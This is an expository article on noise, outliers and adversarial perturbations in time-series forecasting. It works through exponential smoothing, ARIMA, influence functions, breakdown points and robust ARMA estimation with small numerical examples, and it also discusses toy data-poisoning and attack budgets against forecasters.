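# Noise, outliers and adversarial perturbations in time-series forecasting: what robust statistics covers and what it does not

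## What does a forecasting model do with its data, and where can the data be corrupted?

Time-series forecasting predicts the future values of a quantity, such as hourly electricity demand, daily sales or the price of natural gas, from a record of its past values. Grid operators, retailers and traders rely on these forecasts to decide how much power to buy, how many goods to order or what price to agree on. The record is seldom perfect, because meters have random error, clerks mistype digits, and people with money at stake occasionally change the figures on purpose.

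Statisticians and machine-learning researchers both use the word "robustness" for their work on forecasting from bad data. Statisticians have mostly tried to keep forecasts from classical models, such as exponential smoothing and ARIMA, reliable when a few readings are wildly wrong. Machine-learning researchers have mostly studied neural networks and adversarial perturbations, which are changes to the input, limited in size and chosen to do the most harm or to steer the forecast. *Robust Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting* (Yoon, Park and colleagues, 2022) describes adversarial robustness as distinct from the older concept. How much the two differ depends on what a model does with each reading and where a bad reading enters.

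### The forecaster as a function

A forecaster is a function. Its input is the input window, the latest $L$ readings of the series, and its output is a prediction of the next $h$ values:

$$(\hat y_{t+1},\dots,\hat y_{t+h}) = f(y_{t-L+1},\dots,y_t).$$

Some forecasters also take other inputs. In an example from Yoon and colleagues, a sales forecaster may use prices and promotions, and it may output a probability distribution for each future day instead of a single number.

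Simple exponential smoothing is about the plainest function of this kind still in wide use. It has one running number, the level $\ell_t$, which moves part of the way towards each new reading and then serves as the forecast:

$$\ell_t = \alpha y_t + (1-\alpha)\,\ell_{t-1}, \qquad \hat y_{t+1} = \ell_t .$$

The smoothing parameter $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1. If we substitute the same formula for $\ell_{t-1}$, then for $\ell_{t-2}$, and so on back to a starting level $\ell_0$, the recursion unrolls into a weighted average of every reading so far:

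$$\hat y_{t+1} = \alpha y_t + \alpha(1-\alpha)y_{t-1} + \alpha(1-\alpha)^2 y_{t-2} + \dots + \alpha(1-\alpha)^{t-1}y_1 + (1-\alpha)^t \ell_0 .$$

The statistician Rob Hyndman tabulates these weights in *Exponentially weighted forecasts*. With $\alpha = 0.2$, the four latest readings have weights of 0.2, 0.16, 0.128 and about 0.10. With $\alpha = 0.8$, they have weights of 0.8, 0.16, 0.032 and 0.0064. An error of 10 units in the newest reading therefore moves the next forecast by 8 units when $\alpha$ is 0.8 and by only 2 when it is 0.2, but the error takes much longer to fade when $\alpha$ is 0.2. For a given $\alpha$, the method gives the same forecast for every future date. The Holt–Winters method extends it to series with a trend or a seasonal pattern by adding more running numbers of the same sort.

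An autoregression also forms a weighted sum of past readings, but it uses only the last few, and its weights can be negative. Alfeld, Zhu and Barford (2016) give an example in *Data Poisoning Attacks against Autoregressive Models*. The model multiplies the latest value by 0.5 and the one before it by −0.6, then adds the results. If Monday's value is 1 and Tuesday's is 2, the forecast for Wednesday is 0.5 × 2 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.4. Using 0.4 as Wednesday's reading gives a forecast of −1 for Thursday, and repeating the step gives −0.74 for Friday. An error in Tuesday's value therefore affects Friday's forecast through the forecasts for Wednesday and Thursday.

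ARIMA, short for autoregressive integrated moving average, adds two parts to the autoregression. The first step, according to *Operational Research* (2023), a survey of that field, is to make the series stationary, so that its average and variability no longer drift. Modellers commonly do this by differencing, which means subtracting the previous reading from each reading. The model then predicts the differenced series from its own recent values and from its recent forecast errors. Since those errors are readings minus earlier forecasts, the result is still a weighted sum of readings once the parameters are fixed. SAS's *Equations for the Smoothing Models* identifies exponential smoothing as an ARIMA model with one round of differencing, no autoregressive term and one error term, whose coefficient is $\theta = 1-\alpha$. The forecast from that model is the latest reading minus $\theta$ times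 the latest error, or $y_t - (1-\alpha)(y_t - \ell_{t-1})$, which rearranges into the smoothing recursion above.

In a neural forecaster, $f$ is a network with thousands or millions of parameters. A reading has no fixed weight, because the effect of changing it depends on the other values in the window. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting* (Anand and Pappas, 2026) describes one such model, trained on a single customer's electricity use. It predicts the next 12 hours from the past 84, with an average error of 6.53%.

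A time-series foundation model is a large network pretrained on many series from many fields. The user supplies a window from a new series and gets a forecast without further training. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested six of these models in *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?*, keeping their released parameters frozen. For short-term forecasts, they gave each model the latest 128 readings.

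### Two uses of the data

Data enter this process twice. First, someone uses a stretch of history to estimate the parameters ($\alpha$, the autoregressive coefficients or the network's weights). Later, the fitted function turns a window of recent readings into a forecast. Corruption of the history is training-time corruption, and a deliberate change to the window of a model already fitted is a test-time attack. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, makes the same distinction in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, where it uses the terms poisoning and evasion. Not everyone uses the terms this way. Alfeld and colleagues use "poisoning" in their title for a test-time attack, in which the model is fixed and the attacker alters only the past values that go into it.

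*Robust Forecasting with Exponential and Holt–Winters Smoothing* (Gelper, Fried and Croux, 2010) describes how outliers, readings that do not fit the process behind the rest, do damage by both routes. An outlier enters the recursion and pulls the level towards it. It also distorts the choice of $\alpha$, which forecasters usually make by minimising the sum of squared forecast errors. After an outlier, the level is wrong by $\alpha$ times the outlier's size, so the next few forecasts miss, and minimising the squared errors favours an $\alpha$ that keeps those misses small. In a long series, a reading 60 units too high adds roughly 1,200 to the sum of squares through these later misses if $\alpha$ is 0.5, and roughly 190 if $\alpha$ is 0.1. Gelper and colleagues accordingly find that one very large error typically pushes the smoothing parameters towards zero. The model then reacts slowly to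 real changes long after the outlier's direct effect on the level has faded.

Neural forecasters are usually trained on examples taken from a window that slides along the series one step at a time. If each window holds four readings and the model forecasts one step ahead, a series of ten readings yields six training examples, and the fourth reading is an input in four of them. One corrupted value therefore spoils several examples. The overlap also restricts an attacker at test time. Su, Bao and Zhang (2026), in *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting*, object that earlier attacks treated every window separately and so gave the same moment different false values in different windows, which is impossible in a real record because it holds only one value for each moment.

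How cleanly the two uses of data, fitting the model and making forecasts, separate depends on the forecaster. Anand and Pappas assume complete separation, with an attack-free history for training and corruption only once the model is running. A foundation model's parameters are not estimated from the user's series, so an attacker who wanted to corrupt training would have to reach the pretraining data. In exponential smoothing, the two uses nearly merge. The level, an estimate of where the series now stands, is itself the forecast, and only $\alpha$ and the starting level are fitted separately. Estimating the level in a way that resists bad readings therefore makes the forecast resist them too, which is not true of estimating a network's parameters in advance.

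### One series, corrupted in three ways

Suppose a workshop records its electricity use in kilowatt-hours for ten days and forecasts day 11 by exponential smoothing, with $\alpha = 0.5$ and a starting level of 100. The table shows the true readings and three corrupted versions. All the numbers are invented.

| Version | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Forecast for day 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
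| True readings | 100 | 102 | 99 | 101 | 98 | 100 | 103 | 101 | 99 | 100 | 100.04 |
| Noise | 99 | 103 | 98 | 103 | 98 | 101 | 101 | 103 | 98 | 99 | 99.46 |
| Outlier | 100 | 102 | 99 | 101 | 98 | 100 | 103 | 161 | 99 | 100 | 107.54 |
| Adversarial perturbation | 102 | 104 | 101 | 103 | 100 | 102 | 105 | 103 | 101 | 102 | 102.04 |

Noise is random error in the readings that doesn't depend on the forecaster. Here the errors range from −2 to +2 and partly cancel, so the forecast falls by only 0.58. The outlier is a recording mistake on day 8, where someone wrote 161 instead of 101. By day 10 that reading has a weight of only 0.125, but the error of 60 still raises the forecast by 7.5.

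In the last row, someone who profits from a high forecast has altered the readings, each by at most 2. Every weight in exponential smoothing is positive, so the attacker does best by raising all ten readings by 2, which raises the forecast by almost exactly 2. None of these changes is larger than the largest change in the noisy row.

The most effective perturbation depends on the forecaster. In the autoregression of Alfeld and colleagues, an attacker who can change each day's value by 0.1 raises Wednesday's forecast most by raising Tuesday's value and lowering Monday's, which adds 0.05 + 0.06 = 0.11. Raising both values would lower the forecast by 0.01.

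### Budgets

A budget is the limit on a perturbation. Write $\delta_i$ for the change to reading $i$, the corrupted value minus the true one. Three limits are common, and each corresponds to what mathematicians call a norm, a measure of the size of a list of numbers:

- The largest change to any reading, $\max_i |\delta_i|$, is the $\ell_\infty$ norm. Su and colleagues describe it as the most common choice.
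- The average squared change, $\frac{1}{L}\sum_i \delta_i^2$, is the square of the $\ell_2$ norm divided by the number of readings.
- The number of changed readings, the count of $i$ with $\delta_i \neq 0$, goes by the name of the $\ell_0$ norm, though strictly it is not one.

| Version | Largest change | Average squared change | Readings changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 2 | 1.8 | 9 |
| Outlier | 60 | 360 | 1 |
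| Adversarial perturbation | 2 | 4 | 10 |

The outlier is by far the largest corruption on the first two measures and the smallest on the third. This difference matters for any comparison because contamination, the usual model of outliers in robust statistics, replaces a fraction of the data with arbitrary values, which limits how many values change but not by how much.

The best attack also depends on the budget. If the limit on the workshop's series is an average squared change of 4, raising every reading by 2 uses the whole budget, mostly on old readings with little weight. Adding about 5.5 to day 10, 2.7 to day 9, and half as much for each earlier day works better, raising the forecast by 3.65. If the limit is one reading changed by any amount, the attacker can move the forecast as far as they like by changing day 10. An error of 60 there moves it by 30, four times as far as the accident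 on day 8.

Researchers often combine limits for this reason. Zhang and colleagues cap both the fraction of readings an attacker may change and the size of each change. When the fraction is one quarter, the attacker may alter 32 of the 128 readings. Alfeld and colleagues base their limits on the attacker's circumstances. Someone who inflates a website's traffic with hijacked computers can add only a limited number of false visits a day and cannot remove real ones, while a trader with a store of fuel can change the past values only by a fixed total amount.

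### Four questions that separate the cases

Unlike noise and most outliers, an adversarial perturbation is chosen by someone with a motive. In Alfeld and colleagues' example, that person is a gas trader who gains when the other party to a contract forecasts badly. *Detect, Repair and Audit* (2026) models an energy system in which false meter readings bias a local forecast and lead to wrong decisions in a power market.

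An attacker, unlike a faulty sensor, can use knowledge of the forecaster. The attacker may have the model and all its parameters (the white-box case) or may only be able to send inputs and observe the forecasts (the black-box case). With simple models, the difference between the two cases can be small. In the example above, someone who sees the forecasts 0.4, −1 and −0.74, and knows that Tuesday's value was 2 and that the model uses two past values, can recover both coefficients exactly by solving two equations.

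A probability distribution limits noise, a cap on the fraction of corrupted data usually limits outliers, and a budget of the kinds above limits an attacker. Anand and Pappas limit attacks with an alarm instead of a norm. The alarm compares incoming readings with earlier forecasts, and they allow any attack that does not set it off more often than its normal rate of false alarms. They argue that real attackers worry more about detection than about an arbitrary cap on size.

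Studies measure loss in different ways. Gelper and colleagues judge a smoothing parameter by forecast errors, the gaps between forecasts and the readings that followed. An attacker cannot know future readings, so Zhang and colleagues measure how far an untargeted attack moves the forecast from the one the model would have made on clean data. Alfeld and colleagues measure the forecast's distance from the attacker's target. These measures can give conflicting results. If the workshop uses 103 kilowatt-hours on day 11, the perturbation that raised the forecast from 100.04 to 102.04 has reduced the forecast error from 2.96 to 0.96, even though the attacker got what they wanted.

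## What counts as noise or an outlier in a time series, and how is robustness to them measured?

Forecasting models such as ARIMA already contain randomness, so a surprising reading need not be a faulty one. In the first-order autoregression, or AR(1), each value is a fraction of the previous value plus a random shock:

$$x_t = \phi x_{t-1} + a_t .$$

Statisticians call the shock $a_t$ an innovation. It is a real event, such as a cold night that raises electricity use, and it also affects later values of the series. Measurement noise $e_t$ changes the recorded value $y_t = x_t + e_t$ but not the true series $x_t$. Outliers can arise in the process itself or only in the record.

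### Types of outlier

According to *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of the field, A. J. Fox first raised the issue in a 1972 paper that distinguished innovation outliers from additive outliers. An innovation outlier is an unusually large $a_t$, and an additive outlier is a large error in a single reading. The table shows the effect of each when $\phi = 0.5$ and the outlier has size 8. The residual is the one-step forecast error, here $y_t - 0.5\,y_{t-1}$.

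| | Day 3 | Day 4 | Day 5 | Day 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Innovation outlier: change in readings | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Innovation outlier: change in residuals | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Additive outlier: change in readings | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Additive outlier: change in residuals | 8 | −4 | 0 | 0 |

The innovation outlier persists in the readings, halving each day, while the additive outlier is gone by day 4. The pattern reverses in the residuals, where the additive outlier lasts longer. Agostinelli (2024), in *Comments on "Challenges of cellwise outliers"*, derives the same reversal for all ARMA models, which are ARIMA models without differencing.

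On day 3, the innovation outlier and the additive outlier look identical. The AR(1) forecast for day 4 rises by 4 in both cases, which is correct after an innovation outlier but 4 too high after an additive one. Later readings do not fully distinguish the two either because, as Agostinelli points out, an additive outlier of 8 on day 3 leaves exactly the same record as two innovation outliers, one of 8 on day 3 and one of −4 on day 4. A statistician can do no better than prefer the explanation with fewer outliers.

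Additive outliers distort estimates of $\phi$ more than innovation outliers do. If each reading is plotted against the one before it, $\phi$ is the slope of the cloud of points. An innovation outlier produces a point near (8, 4), which is far out but on the true line, so it helps to estimate the slope. An additive outlier produces a point near (8, 0), which pulls the estimated slope towards zero. Ma and Genton (2000), in *Highly Robust Estimation of the Autocovariance Function*, call additive outliers much more dangerous and note that standard robust estimators can typically cope with innovation outliers.

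A replacement outlier overwrites the true value, as when a broken sensor records 999 whatever the temperature. *Robustification of Elliott's on-line EM algorithm for HMMs* (2013) groups replacement outliers with additive ones because neither spreads to later readings. Several outliers in a row form a patch. Muma and Zoubir (2016), in *Bounded Influence Propagation τ-Estimation*, allow a patch to cover up to half the series, and call outliers isolated if at least one good reading separates any two of them.

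A level shift moves every reading from some date onwards by the same amount, as when a workshop installs a new machine. In the ARIMA model that corresponds to exponential smoothing, an innovation outlier of size $h$ raises that day's reading by $h$ and every later reading by $\alpha h$, so it combines a spike with a level shift. Exponential smoothing therefore moves its level by $\alpha$ times each forecast error.

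An outlier can also be a correct measurement. For electricity demand, Muma and Zoubir give the examples of holidays, major sporting events and strikes. The meter readings on those days are correct, but a model of ordinary days does not fit them.

### A contamination model for series

Muler, Peña and Yohai (2009), in *Robust Estimation for ARMA Models*, cover most of these cases with one formula. The observed series is

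$$y_t = (1-\xi_t)\,x_t + \xi_t\,w_t ,$$

where $x_t$ is the clean series, $w_t$ is the contamination, and $\xi_t$ is a switch that equals 1 for a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the readings and 0 for the rest. In the simplest version, the switch is 1 with a small probability, say 0.05, independently each day, so about one reading in twenty comes from $w_t$. Setting $w_t = x_t + \nu_t$, where $\nu_t$ is an independent error, gives additive outliers. A $w_t$ unrelated to $x_t$ gives replacement outliers, and a switch that tends to stay at 1 for several days gives patches. A level shift fits the formula badly, because it changes every reading after a certain date, and that may be most of the record.

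Innovation outliers enter through the distribution of the shocks instead. A shock comes from the usual distribution $F$ with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and from some wilder distribution $H$ with probability $\varepsilon$:

$$F_\varepsilon = (1-\varepsilon)F + \varepsilon H .$$

This mixture is the Tukey–Huber contamination model, which statisticians use for all kinds of data. In *Challenges of cellwise outliers*, Raymaekers and Rousseeuw (2023) require $\varepsilon$ to be below one half and allow $H$ to be any distribution.

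Realistic values of $\varepsilon$ can be substantial. Ma and Genton cite estimates from the 1970s that measured data may contain 10–15% outlying values, and in some cases as many as 30%.

### How one bad reading spreads

Most ways of fitting an ARMA model look for the parameters that make the residuals small. What matters is therefore how many residuals a bad reading disturbs. In an autoregression of order $p$, or AR($p$), the residual is

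$$r_t = y_t - \phi_1 y_{t-1} - \dots - \phi_p y_{t-p} .$$

Each reading appears in up to $p+1$ residuals, once as the forecast target and $p$ times as an input. An additive outlier of size $h$ at time $t$ changes the residuals at times $t, t+1, \dots, t+p$ by $h, -\phi_1 h, \dots, -\phi_p h$.

If the model also has a moving-average part, each residual depends on earlier residuals, and Muler and colleagues note that one outlier can then affect all later residuals. Exponential smoothing has such a part. An outlier of size $h$ changes its successive residuals by $h$, $-\alpha h$, $-\alpha(1-\alpha)h$ and so on. These changes shrink but never reach zero. In the workshop's series, with $\alpha = 0.5$, the reading that was 60 too high on day 8 changed the residuals of days 8, 9 and 10 by 60, −30 and −15.

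Raymaekers and Rousseeuw show that a few bad readings can contaminate most of the data used to fit an autoregressive model. They simulated 1,000 readings from an AR(3) model with coefficients 0.5, 0.2 and 0.2 and shocks of standard deviation 1, then set every seventh reading to 10. Fitting an AR(3) uses rows of four consecutive readings, so although only 14% of the readings were bad, 57% of the rows contained a bad one. Least squares estimated the coefficients as 0.11, 0.11 and 0.08. Least trimmed squares, a robust regression method that ignores the rows with the largest residuals, did no better overall, with 0.73, 0.02 and 0.01, because it works only when most rows are clean. Two "cellwise" methods, which judge each reading separately instead of rejecting whole rows, came close to the true coefficients, with one estimating 0.52, 0.21 and 0.17.

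Agostinelli repeated the simulation with outliers of 4 instead of 10. The method that had given those estimates now flagged none of the outliers, and its estimates became 0.31, 0.28 and 0.07. Moderate errors can therefore do more harm than much larger ones when a method works by detecting outliers.

### Influence and breakdown: the mean and the median

Robust statistics has two standard measures of the harm bad data can do to an estimate. The influence function measures the effect of a vanishingly small amount of contamination, and the breakdown point measures how large a share of the data must be contaminated before the estimate can become arbitrarily wrong.

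Write $T(F)$ for the value of an estimator when the data have distribution $F$, and $\Delta_x$ for a distribution that always gives the value $x$. The influence function, which the statistician Frank Hampel introduced, is

$$\mathrm{IF}(x,T,F) = \lim_{\varepsilon\to 0^+} \frac{T\big((1-\varepsilon)F+\varepsilon\Delta_x\big) - T(F)}{\varepsilon} .$$

It is the change in the estimate per unit of contamination at $x$. The gross-error sensitivity is its largest size over all possible values of $x$:

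$$\gamma^*(T,F) = \sup_x \left|\mathrm{IF}(x,T,F)\right| .$$

For the mean, contamination turns $\mu$ into $(1-\varepsilon)\mu + \varepsilon x$. Subtracting $\mu$ and dividing by $\varepsilon$ gives the influence function $x-\mu$. Its magnitude grows without limit as $x$ moves away from $\mu$, so the gross-error sensitivity is infinite.

For the median, suppose that $x$ lies above the true median $M$. The new median is the point $m$ below which half of the mixed distribution lies, so $(1-\varepsilon)F(m) = \tfrac12$. For small $\varepsilon$ this means $F(m) \approx \tfrac12 + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}$, and the median has moved up by about $\varepsilon/(2f(M))$, where $f$ is the density of the clean data. Contamination below the median moves it down by the same amount. The influence function is therefore

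$$\mathrm{IF}(x,\text{median},F) = \frac{\operatorname{sign}(x-M)}{2f(M)} ,$$

which does not depend on how far away $x$ is. For normally distributed data with standard deviation $\sigma$, the gross-error sensitivity is $\sigma\sqrt{\pi/2}$, or about $1.25\sigma$. If 1% of the data sits 60 standard deviations above the centre, the mean moves by 0.6 standard deviations and the median by about 0.013.

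The breakdown point is the smallest fraction of the data that someone would have to replace to push the estimate beyond all bounds:

$$\varepsilon_n^*(T,y) = \min\left\{\frac{m}{n} : \sup_{\tilde y}\,|T(\tilde y)-T(y)| = \infty\right\} ,$$

where $\tilde y$ ranges over all the data sets that differ from $y$ in at most $m$ of the $n$ readings. Some writers, including Ma and Genton, give the largest fraction that an estimator survives instead, which is one reading fewer.

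A single bad reading can move the mean by any amount, so the mean's breakdown point is $1/n$, which approaches zero in a long record. The median of ten readings is the average of the fifth and sixth in order of size. With four wild values, both of these can still be good readings, but with five they may not be, so the median's breakdown point is 50%. In the workshop's ten days of readings, the mean is 100.3 and the median is 100. Recording 101 as 161 raises the mean to 106.3, and recording it as 1,610 raises the mean to 251.2, but the median stays at 100 in both cases.

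The median is less precise than the mean when the data are clean. For independent readings, the variance of an estimate in a large sample is the average of the squared influence function divided by $n$. For normal data this gives $\sigma^2/n$ for the mean and $(\pi/2)\,\sigma^2/n$ for the median. The ratio of the mean's variance to the median's, about 64%, is the median's efficiency, so the median needs about 57% more readings to match the mean's precision.

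| Normal data | Influence function | Gross-error sensitivity | Breakdown point (large $n$) | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | $x-\mu$ | infinite | 0 | 100% |
| Median | $\pm 1.25\sigma$ | $1.25\sigma$ | 50% | 64% |

### Why dependence lowers the breakdown point

Unlike the mean and median, forecasting models depend on the order of the readings, because their parameters describe how each reading relates to earlier ones. The basic measure of this relationship is the autocovariance at lag $h$, written $\gamma(h)$, which is the covariance between readings $h$ steps apart. $\gamma(0)$ is the variance.

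Reisen and Fajardo (2011), in *Robust estimation in time series with long and short memory properties*, work out what additive outliers do to it. If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of readings has an error of $+c$ or $-c$, each sign being equally likely, the variance rises by $\varepsilon c^2$ and the autocovariances at all other lags stay the same. In an AR(1), least squares in effect divides the lag-one autocovariance by the variance, so in a long record the estimate settles at

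$$\hat\phi = \phi\,\frac{\gamma(0)}{\gamma(0)+\varepsilon c^2} .$$

With $\phi = 0.5$ and shocks of variance 1, the clean series has variance 1.33. Errors of size 10 in 1% of the readings add 1 to this variance and reduce the estimate of $\phi$ from 0.5 to 0.29. For errors of size $c$ in a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the readings, the estimate's rate of change at $\varepsilon = 0$ is the influence function, $-\phi c^2/\gamma(0)$. Its magnitude grows with the square of the error size, so the gross-error sensitivity is infinite.

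For dependent data, the influence function also varies with the type and timing of the outliers, so Muma and Zoubir define it for a particular contamination process and not just for a value $x$. They calculated it for a first-order autoregression (AR(1)) with additive outliers and found it bounded for their own robust estimator. They knew of no explicit calculation for any model more complicated than an AR(1) or a first-order moving average.

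The breakdown point suffers from dependence because each reading enters several terms. An autocovariance at lag $h$ comes from pairs of readings $h$ steps apart, and most readings belong to two pairs, one with an earlier reading and one with a later reading. Ma and Genton describe the worst arrangement: $h$ good readings, then $h$ bad ones, then $h$ good ones, and so on until the bad ones run out. No pair then contains two bad readings, so none of the damage overlaps, and the fraction of bad pairs is about twice the fraction of bad readings. Their temporal breakdown point $\varepsilon^{t}_n$ takes the worst case over positions as well as values. It is related to the ordinary breakdown point $\varepsilon^*_n$, which counts bad pairs, by

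$$\frac{n-h}{2n}\,\varepsilon_n^* \;\le\; \varepsilon_n^{t} \;\le\; \tfrac12\,\varepsilon_n^* .$$

An autocovariance estimator can tolerate at most 25% bad readings, because each reading can appear in two terms and no sensible estimator of spread can remain reliable when more than half of its terms are bad. *On Nonparametric Estimation of Covariograms* (2024) gives the same maximum. The usual sample autocovariance has a breakdown point of zero.

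Autoregressions of higher order tolerate a smaller share of outliers. Raymaekers and Rousseeuw explain that an outlier enters $p+1$ rows in an autoregression of order $p$, so a regression method that tolerates 50% bad rows may tolerate only a fraction $1/(2p+2)$ of bad readings. That is 25% for an AR(1) and 12.5% for an AR(3), less than the 14% in their simulation. Differencing the series first halves the limit, because each reading then enters two differences. The limit applies to regression methods whose answers stay consistent when the inputs are rescaled or recombined. The cellwise methods exceeded it by checking individual readings before forming rows.

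Dependence also makes breakdown harder to define. In a stationary AR(1), $\phi$ lies between −1 and 1. Genton (2003), in *Breakdown-point for Spatially and Temporally Correlated Observations*, shows that a single huge outlier moves the usual estimate of $\phi$ to 0, the centre of that range. If a patch of $m$ readings all have the same huge error, the estimate tends to $(m-1)/m$, which is 0.8 for a patch of five. If the errors alternate in sign, it tends to $-(m-1)/m$. A definition that requires the estimate to reach −1 or 1 would therefore put the breakdown point close to 100%, even though one huge outlier is enough to push the estimate to about 0 whatever the other readings are.

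Genton and Lucas (2003), in *Comprehensive definitions of breakdown points for independent and dependent observations*, avoid specifying in advance where a broken estimate must go. Choose a measure of badness $R$, such as the estimate's bias. Take a pattern of outliers $z$, let their size grow without limit, and add them to every clean series $y'$ that might have occurred. Collect the resulting badness values in a set:

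$$R^*(z) = \{\,R(\hat\theta(y'+z)) : y' \in \mathcal{Y}\,\} .$$

The breakdown point is the smallest fraction of outliers for which some pattern makes this set finite:

$$\varepsilon^* = \inf\{\varepsilon : R^*(z_\varepsilon)\ \text{is finite for some pattern } z_\varepsilon \text{ with a fraction } \varepsilon \text{ of outliers}\} .$$

A working estimator gives different answers for different clean series, so the set of possible values is infinite. Once the outliers alone determine the answer, only a few values remain. The only remaining value is infinity for the mean and the distance from 0 to the true $\phi$ for the usual AR(1) estimate, so the definition gives both a breakdown point of zero.

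The counting argument can even overestimate the breakdown point. Least median of squares, which minimises the median squared residual, has a breakdown point of 50% in ordinary regression. Halving that would give 25% for an AR(1), but Genton reports 22.1% under the new definition.

### What the measures promise and assume

Contamination below the breakdown point will not make an estimate useless, but it can still make it inaccurate. In one of Ma and Genton's simulations, random values with ten times the usual standard deviation replaced about 10% of the readings in series of 100 from an AR(1) with $\phi = 0.5$. The true variance was 1.33, while the classical estimate averaged 14.80 and the robust one 1.94. At lag one, where the true autocovariance was 0.67, the robust average of 1.16 was further off than the classical 0.40. Dividing each lag-one average by the matching variance gives a correlation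 of about 0.60 for the robust method and 0.03 for the classical one, against a true value of 0.5. The robust method kept the pattern of dependence that a forecaster needs, but 10% contamination still biased its estimates, despite being well below the 25% breakdown point.

Both measures also assume that the uncontaminated majority of the data is worth learning from. Muler and colleagues aim to estimate the parameters of the central model $x_t$ from the contaminated series $y_t$. A forecast built on those parameters predicts $x_{t+1}$, the value the series would take on an ordinary day. If there is a strike or a holiday the next day, the forecast can be badly wrong even when the parameter estimates are accurate.

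Making an estimator more robust to outliers can make it less efficient on clean data. The scale measure in Ma and Genton's estimator is about 82% efficient on clean normal data. Changing one setting raises this to about 99% but lowers the temporal breakdown point from 25% to 2.3%. That might be a reasonable tradeoff for data from a well-maintained meter, but not for data with 10% outliers.

A high breakdown point for the parameter estimates does not give the forecast a high breakdown point. Even if a robust method estimates $\phi$ exactly, the next AR(1) forecast is $\phi$ times the latest reading, so an outlier in that reading can move the forecast without limit, as in the workshop example. As a function of the input window, the forecast has the same breakdown point as the mean. Protecting it also requires a robust filter, which replaces a surprising reading with a less extreme one before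 the forecaster uses it.

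## How do robust versions of ARIMA and exponential smoothing protect a forecast?

The ARMA method that Muler and colleagues published in 2009 and the exponential smoothing method that Gelper and colleagues published in 2010 both compare each reading with its forecast and limit the influence of any large difference. The first mainly protects the model's parameters, while the second also protects the readings that enter the forecast.

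### Why a robust loss is not enough for ARMA models

Least squares chooses the parameters that make the sum of squared residuals smallest, so one residual of 60 counts as much as 3,600 residuals of 1. An M-estimate replaces the square with a function $\rho$ that levels off. It chooses the parameters $\beta$ that minimise

$$\frac{1}{n-p}\sum_{t=p+1}^{n}\rho\!\left(\frac{r_t(\beta)}{\hat\sigma}\right),$$

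where $r_t$ is the residual and $\hat\sigma$ is a robust estimate of the residuals' usual size. In the version that Muler and colleagues tested, $\rho(x)$ is $x^2/2$ up to $x=2$ and constant beyond $x=3$, so a residual of 60 standard deviations costs no more than a residual of 3.

M-estimates work well against innovation outliers, which disturb only one residual each. They work badly against additive outliers, which also disturb later residuals. Limiting the loss from each residual does not help when most residuals are bad. Muler and colleagues computed the worst-case error for very long series and found that, once the share of additive outliers passes a threshold, the worst outliers drive the M-estimate of an AR(1) coefficient to zero, whatever the coefficient's true value. For a first-order moving average, the threshold is zero.

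Another approach is to find the outliers and subtract their effects. Chen and Liu (1993), in *Joint Estimation of Model Parameters and Outlier Effects in Time Series*, fit the model, test every reading, subtract the effect of the most suspicious one, and repeat until they find no more outliers. They then re-estimate the parameters and all the outlier effects together. According to Muler and colleagues, the weakness of such procedures is masking, where several outliers with similar effects can hide one another.

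### From the Masreliez filter to bounded innovations

The Masreliez filter, named after its inventor, stops an outlier from spreading by cleaning the series one reading at a time. For an AR(1) with mean zero, it works as follows:

$$\hat y_t = \phi\,y^*_{t-1}, \qquad r_t = y_t - \hat y_t, \qquad y^*_t = \hat y_t + s_t\,\eta\!\left(\frac{r_t}{s_t}\right).$$

Here $s_t$ is the usual size of a forecast error, and $\eta$ is a function that leaves small values unchanged and limits large ones. The cleaned value $y^*_t$ equals the reading unless the residual is large, in which case it lies closer to the forecast than the reading does. The next forecast uses the cleaned value instead of the reading.

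Several statisticians based parameter estimates on these filtered residuals. Muler and colleagues point out that the estimates are slightly wrong even with unlimited clean data, and that no theory describes their sampling error, so they come without tests or confidence intervals.

Muler and colleagues therefore moved the limit from the filter into a model of the series. An ordinary ARMA model expresses each value as the current shock plus a weighted sum of all past shocks. Their bounded innovation propagation model replaces each past shock $a$ with a limited version, $c = \sigma\,\eta(a/\sigma)$, where $\sigma$ is the usual size of a shock:

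$$y_t = \mu + a_t + \lambda_1 c_{t-1} + \lambda_2 c_{t-2} + \lambda_3 c_{t-3} + \dots$$

The weights $\lambda_i$ are the same as in the ordinary model ($\phi^i$ for an AR(1)). A shock has its full effect on the day it occurs and only a limited effect afterwards. The model doesn't need to be a true description of the data, because its purpose is to supply residuals. For an AR(1) with mean zero, these are

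$$a^b_t = y_t - \phi\left[\,y_{t-1} - a^b_{t-1} + \sigma\,\eta\!\left(\frac{a^b_{t-1}}{\sigma}\right)\right],$$

and the expression in square brackets is yesterday's cleaned reading, almost exactly as in the Masreliez filter.

The next table applies both kinds of residual to the earlier example, with $\phi=0.5$, an outlier of size 8, and every other shock equal to zero. It uses $\sigma=1$ and the $\eta$ that Muler and colleagues used, which leaves values up to 2 unchanged and then falls to zero at 3.

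| | Day 3 | Day 4 | Day 5 | Day 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive outlier: ordinary residuals | 8 | −4 | 0 | 0 |
| Additive outlier: bounded residuals | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Innovation outlier: ordinary residuals | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Innovation outlier: bounded residuals | 8 | 4 | 2 | 0 |

Bounding the residuals limits the effect of an additive outlier, which distorts a single observation, to one day. But it spreads the effect of an innovation outlier, which is a real jump in the series, over three days, because the filter first discards the jump and adjusts to it only afterwards.

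### The two-step estimate

Muler and colleagues compute both kinds of residual and let the data decide between them.

1. The first step estimates the size of the residuals. It uses an M-scale, the value $s$ at which the average of $\rho_1(r_t/s)$ equals half the maximum of $\rho_1$. At least half the residuals would have to be bad to make this scale infinite. The procedure finds the parameters that give the smallest M-scale, once with ordinary residuals and once with bounded ones, and keeps the smaller of the two scales.
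2. The second step fixes that scale and minimises the average of a second function, $\rho_2$, again with both kinds of residual. It keeps the parameters that reach the lower minimum. $\rho_2$ behaves like a square over a wider range than $\rho_1$ (up to 2 standard deviations instead of 0.81), which makes the final estimate more precise on clean data.

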